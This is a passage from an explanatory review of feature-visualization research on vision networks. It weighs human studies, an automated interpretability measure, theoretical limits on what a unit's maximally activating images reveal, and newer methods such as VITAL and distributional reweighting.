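So far, the queries had come from the two ends of a unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with less extreme query photographs but kept the references as extreme as before. They began with queries at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does.

Scores fell sharply with natural references, and almost to chance with optimized ones. When the researchers tried the 95th and 85th percentiles, using only natural references, scores fell further. Units that had been easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. So people learned something useful from natural images about the photographs that activate a unit most, but much less about its general behaviour.

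This test would be unfair if a unit responded to one kind of image at the very top of its range and to another kind just below. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 InceptionV1 units and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate cluster at the top. They took this as evidence that the harder queries involved the same kind of behaviour. This is weak evidence, because two kinds of image with overlapping activations could also produce a single smooth peak.

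### A measure without people

The 2023 responses also made it possible to automate the task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program trained to rate the similarity of two images as people would. Call the high and low references *E*⁺ and *E*⁻, and the high and low queries *q*⁺ and *q*⁻. The similarity *s*(*q*, *E*) is the average DreamSim similarity between one query and all the images in a set. The estimated probability of a correct answer is then

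p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant that sets how confident the program is. In words, *p* is high when the high query looks more like the high references than the low query does, compared with how much each looks like the low references. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks.

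The measure's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's results for individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. They also used the measure to choose untested units that it predicted would be easy or hard to interpret. A group of 236 new participants found the predicted easy units easier than randomly chosen ones, and the predicted hard units harder. The researchers also scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that networks that classify images better tend to have units that are harder to interpret.

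They used natural references for these main results because people had done best with them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also used natural images when asking people to explain two SAE features. Participants saw five top photographs for each feature, with activation scores marked on the patches.

The automated measure also gives some support to the objection that the task favours photographs. DreamSim compares only how images look and has no information about what drives the unit, yet it predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise allows. This shows that visual resemblance is enough to do well with natural references, and a photograph of a baseball usually looks more like another photograph of a baseball than like a pattern of stripes. It doesn't prove that people solve the task in the same way.

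## The case that a neuron's maximum is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour

In the human studies, optimized images helped people predict a unit's response to photographs at the ends of its range, but hardly at all when the photographs were slightly less extreme. One possible reason is that an image at a unit's maximum contains little information about the rest of its behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using an experiment and proofs. Zimmermann and Brendel co-authored both this paper and the human studies.

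The researchers first show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimized images change completely while its behaviour on natural images stays almost the same. Few people would have a reason to do this, so it matters more whether optimized images are also a poor guide to behaviour on natural images in an unaltered network.

### Following an image through the layers

If an optimized image for the class "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues checked this on an unaltered InceptionV1. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each with the 2017 method, and compared these with photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images.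 They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 is that of two photographs from different classes.

Optimized images scored close to 0 for similarity through about the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, photographs of cats had about as little in common with the optimized cat as with photographs of pizzas or airplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

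That conclusion goes beyond what the researchers tested. They tested only class units in the final layer, because it is clear what such a unit should respond to. They did not test hidden units in a middle layer, such as the baseball unit and the other 2017 examples.

The check may also give optimized images low similarity because they isolate one feature, as they are supposed to. An image of stripes without a ball, grass or a glove lacks most of what a baseball photograph contains, so it should leave inactive many units that the photograph activates. Layout may also lower the similarity, because the correlation compares activations position by position, and optimized images often repeat a feature all over the picture.

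Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimized image may have different low-level features from a photograph. But they argue that it should still resemble photographs in the middle and later layers, where the 2017 article describes units as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. They also tested whether optimized images score low merely because they are unfamiliar to the network, using photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO, which has none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection were much more alike than an optimized image and a photograph. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, though the researchers note that optimized images may be further from ImageNet than either collection is.

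This answer is good for class units, since a picture that stands for cats should share some cat parts with photographs of cats. It is weaker for a hidden unit that responds to a single property, because almost everything else in a photograph is irrelevant to that unit.

Passing the check would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which all cows stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow has no effect on the unit. The photographs that activate a unit most pass automatically, because they are real. The check therefore can't detect the mistake that the 2017 argument was about, which is taking a correlated feature for a cause.

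### Two units with the same maximum

The proofs concern what anyone could learn from a unit's extremes, no matter how good the search is. Suppose someone knows which images produce the unit's highest and lowest activations, and knows both values. If they guess the midpoint of those values for any other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the range.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for most of the kinds of function they studied, no method guarantees anything better. Let D(x) be the prediction that some method makes for image x from those four facts. For any function *f* of the given kind, there is another function *g* of that kind with the same four facts for which

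maxₓ |g(x) − D(x)| ≥ (g_max − g_min) / 2

This holds for the functions that neural networks can compute, even when the function is known never to decrease as its inputs increase. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, the bound is a quarter of the range instead of half. The extremes fully determine the function only if it is constant or a straight line in a single variable.

An extension of the earlier toy case shows why. The unit in that case responded to stripes, *s*, and ignored ball shape, *b*. In the extended case, two units respond to both features. Unit A has activation 0.9*s* + 0.1*b*, and unit B has activation 0.1*s* + 0.9*b*.

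| Image | *s* | *b* | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stripes nor ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes without a ball | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Plain ball | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose two units, A and B, have the same minimum, and a perfect search for the image that most activates each one returns the same striped ball. A striped shirt activates A almost fully, at 0.9, and B barely, at 0.1. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which unit they are looking at, so their safest guess for the shirt is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 either way. That error is half of 0.8, the largest difference between the two units. Geirhos and colleagues prove the general result: if two functions share their extremes, any prediction based only on those extremes is wrong about one of them by at least half the largest difference between them.

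Optimization can therefore rule out a feature that has no influence on the neuron, but it can't show which of two influential features matters more. For the baseball unit, the optimized image can't show whether the stripes' colour, width or direction matters most.

The details of the search can restore some of this information. Plain gradient ascent on unit A raises *s* nine times as fast as *b*, so an image taken early in the search would show mostly stripes. But the 2017 recipe uses Adam, whose adaptive steps would raise both at nearly the same rate here.

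A limit on the overall strength of the image would work better. If *s*² + *b*² can't exceed 1, the best image for unit A has *s* ≈ 0.99 and *b* ≈ 0.11, and the best image for unit B reverses these values. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularization could make simple weighted sums predictable in this way. The same kind of limit let Erhan and colleagues recover a first-layer unit's weights from its best image. Units in deeper layers are not weighted sums of pixels, so this isn't guaranteed to work for them.

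### Trained networks may not be the worst case

The theorem shows that misleading functions exist, but not that training produces them. It is also about the error on the worst image, so a prediction could be badly wrong there and still be close for nearly all photographs. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They leave open how often this happens, because answering would require knowing which functions training tends to produce.

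The human studies suggest that trained units are usually not so misleading, at least near the ends of their range. People who had seen only optimized images still did better than chance across dozens of units. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a viewer's assumptions may suit one unit and mislead them about another, and the viewer can't tell in advance which will happen. That is true of any single unit, but to score above chance across dozens, viewers must have had assumptions that suited trained units more often than not.

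The researchers also tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to understand. They took 84 InceptionV1 units from the human studies and started a search from each of a unit's 20 top photographs. People tended to find a unit easier if the direction of steepest ascent turned little in the first steps (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score). The relationship weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure of how straight the search ran was unrelated to the human score. They call this evidence preliminary.

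The theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimized images either. Geirhos and colleagues say their proofs also apply to top dataset examples, since two functions can agree on the ten photographs that activate a unit most and differ on everything else. If extremes are a poor guide to the middle of a unit's range, the natural remedy is to look at images that produce mid-range activations.

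### A model whose preferences are known

A more direct test of whether maxima are informative is to optimize images for something when researchers already know what it responds to. Neuroscientists have established this for several regions of the human visual cortex. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts brain-scan responses to video. For each of seven regions, they optimized still images from five random starts to raise that region's predicted activity relative to the rest of the cortex.

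Most of the images matched what neuroscientists would expect. Those for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, contained small oriented edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organized from V1 to V4. Those for a region that responds most strongly to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. The still images for a motion-sensitive region contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph.

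Bladon and Bent used no learned prior, so that no generator could supply the faces. They limited the image to a coarse grid without colour and mildly penalised the strength of the waves that make it up. These constraints favour broad shapes but contain no information about what usually appears alongside a face. The faces are therefore good evidence that a maximum can reveal an ordinary preference without relying on correlations in photographs.

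The evidence is limited in other ways:

- The paper reports no ratings by people who did not know which region each image was for.
- In the published grid of results, the researchers replaced one face image with the clearest face their method had ever produced.
- The start with the highest activation did not always give the most recognizable face.
- The images for a region that prefers places showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes.
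- The main face image produced about four times as much predicted activity as a photograph of a face (0.339 against 0.080), though they tested only one photograph.

The results are also about the model, not the brain. The 2017 argument is that optimization can separate the part of a face that matters from the parts that come with it, which is harder than recovering a broad preference for faces.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

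By contrast, VITAL, a method from Görgün and colleagues, relies on reference photographs and produces far more recognizable images than the older methods. The table shows the percentage of class images assigned to the intended class by the network being studied and by CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. ViT-L-16 is a vision transformer.

| Images | ResNet50 | CLIP, on ResNet50's images | ViT-L-16 | CLIP, on ViT-L-16's images |
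|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

Görgün and colleagues compared optimized images with the 50 photographs that most activated each of 90 hidden units in ResNet50. VITAL's images activated the unit more strongly than these photographs in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 31% for the 2017 method and 26% for MACO. VITAL's images activate units about as much as these photographs do, so they are far less extreme than the optimized images that Borowski and colleagues used.

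Besides collecting ratings, Görgün and colleagues asked 42 people to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. On nine hidden units, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL images, 89% with MACO images and 87% with images from the 2017 method. They report no scores for people who saw natural images or no references. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, people did well on a similar task without any references, so the scores may be high partly because the task was easy.

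VITAL's dependence on photographs brings correlations back. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues use relevance weights to keep these correlations out, but the class images in the table come from the version without the weights. When they added the weights for a mushroom class, the image lost the stem and kept mainly the cap. They describe a trade-off between images that people understand and images that are faithful to the network. Some of what makes the class images recognizable probably comes from the photographs rather than from what drives the unit.

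Another of their experiments supports this. Adding 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set lowered CLIP's accuracy on ResNet50's images from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 itself still classified 99.9% of them correctly. The choice of photographs can change the image a great deal without affecting whether the network recognizes it. VITAL would probably do well on the layer-by-layer check, but only because it is designed to match activations in earlier layers.

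### Reweighting natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to describe a unit by how it changes the whole range of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image x and a(x) is its activation, the new distribution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(β a(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 3, an image with activation 1 becomes about 20 times as likely relative to an image with activation 0. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence.

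From this point of view, both older methods are biased. Choosing photographs above a cutoff tends to include many that only just qualify, so a slightly different cutoff can change the selection and the apparent meaning of the unit. An optimized image is a single extreme point, which can be unlike any typical input. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would ever see it. Regularization also biases the optimized image towards properties such as smoothness.

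One of their examples shows how someone who saw only a feature's most extreme images would miss what activates it weakly. At low activation, the images contained green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. At high activation, they consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more.

Zhou and colleagues approximate the distribution of natural images with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and push each step towards higher activation. They tested the method on 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept. All six gave the new method a higher average than MACO. The four people's averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57 for the new method and from 1.02 to 2.77 for MACO.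 These ratings measure whether a concept is clear, not whether it is correct, and the raters did not score the photographs that activate each feature most.

The results also depend on the diffusion model. With one trained only on faces, an automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. The researchers acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

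This method preserves correlations by design. The original toy unit responds only to stripes, and 98 of the 100 equally striped photographs show balls. All 100 produce the same activation, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and balls still appear in 98% of them whatever the value of β. A viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the unit detects balls.

But reweighting can distinguish units A and B even though they share a maximum. With β = 3, reweighting by unit A raises the probability of an image of stripes without a ball, relative to a plain ball, by a factor of about 11, and reweighting by unit B does the reverse. This works only if natural images include both striped things that aren't balls and balls without stripes. Even without such images, optimization can exclude a feature that has no influence.
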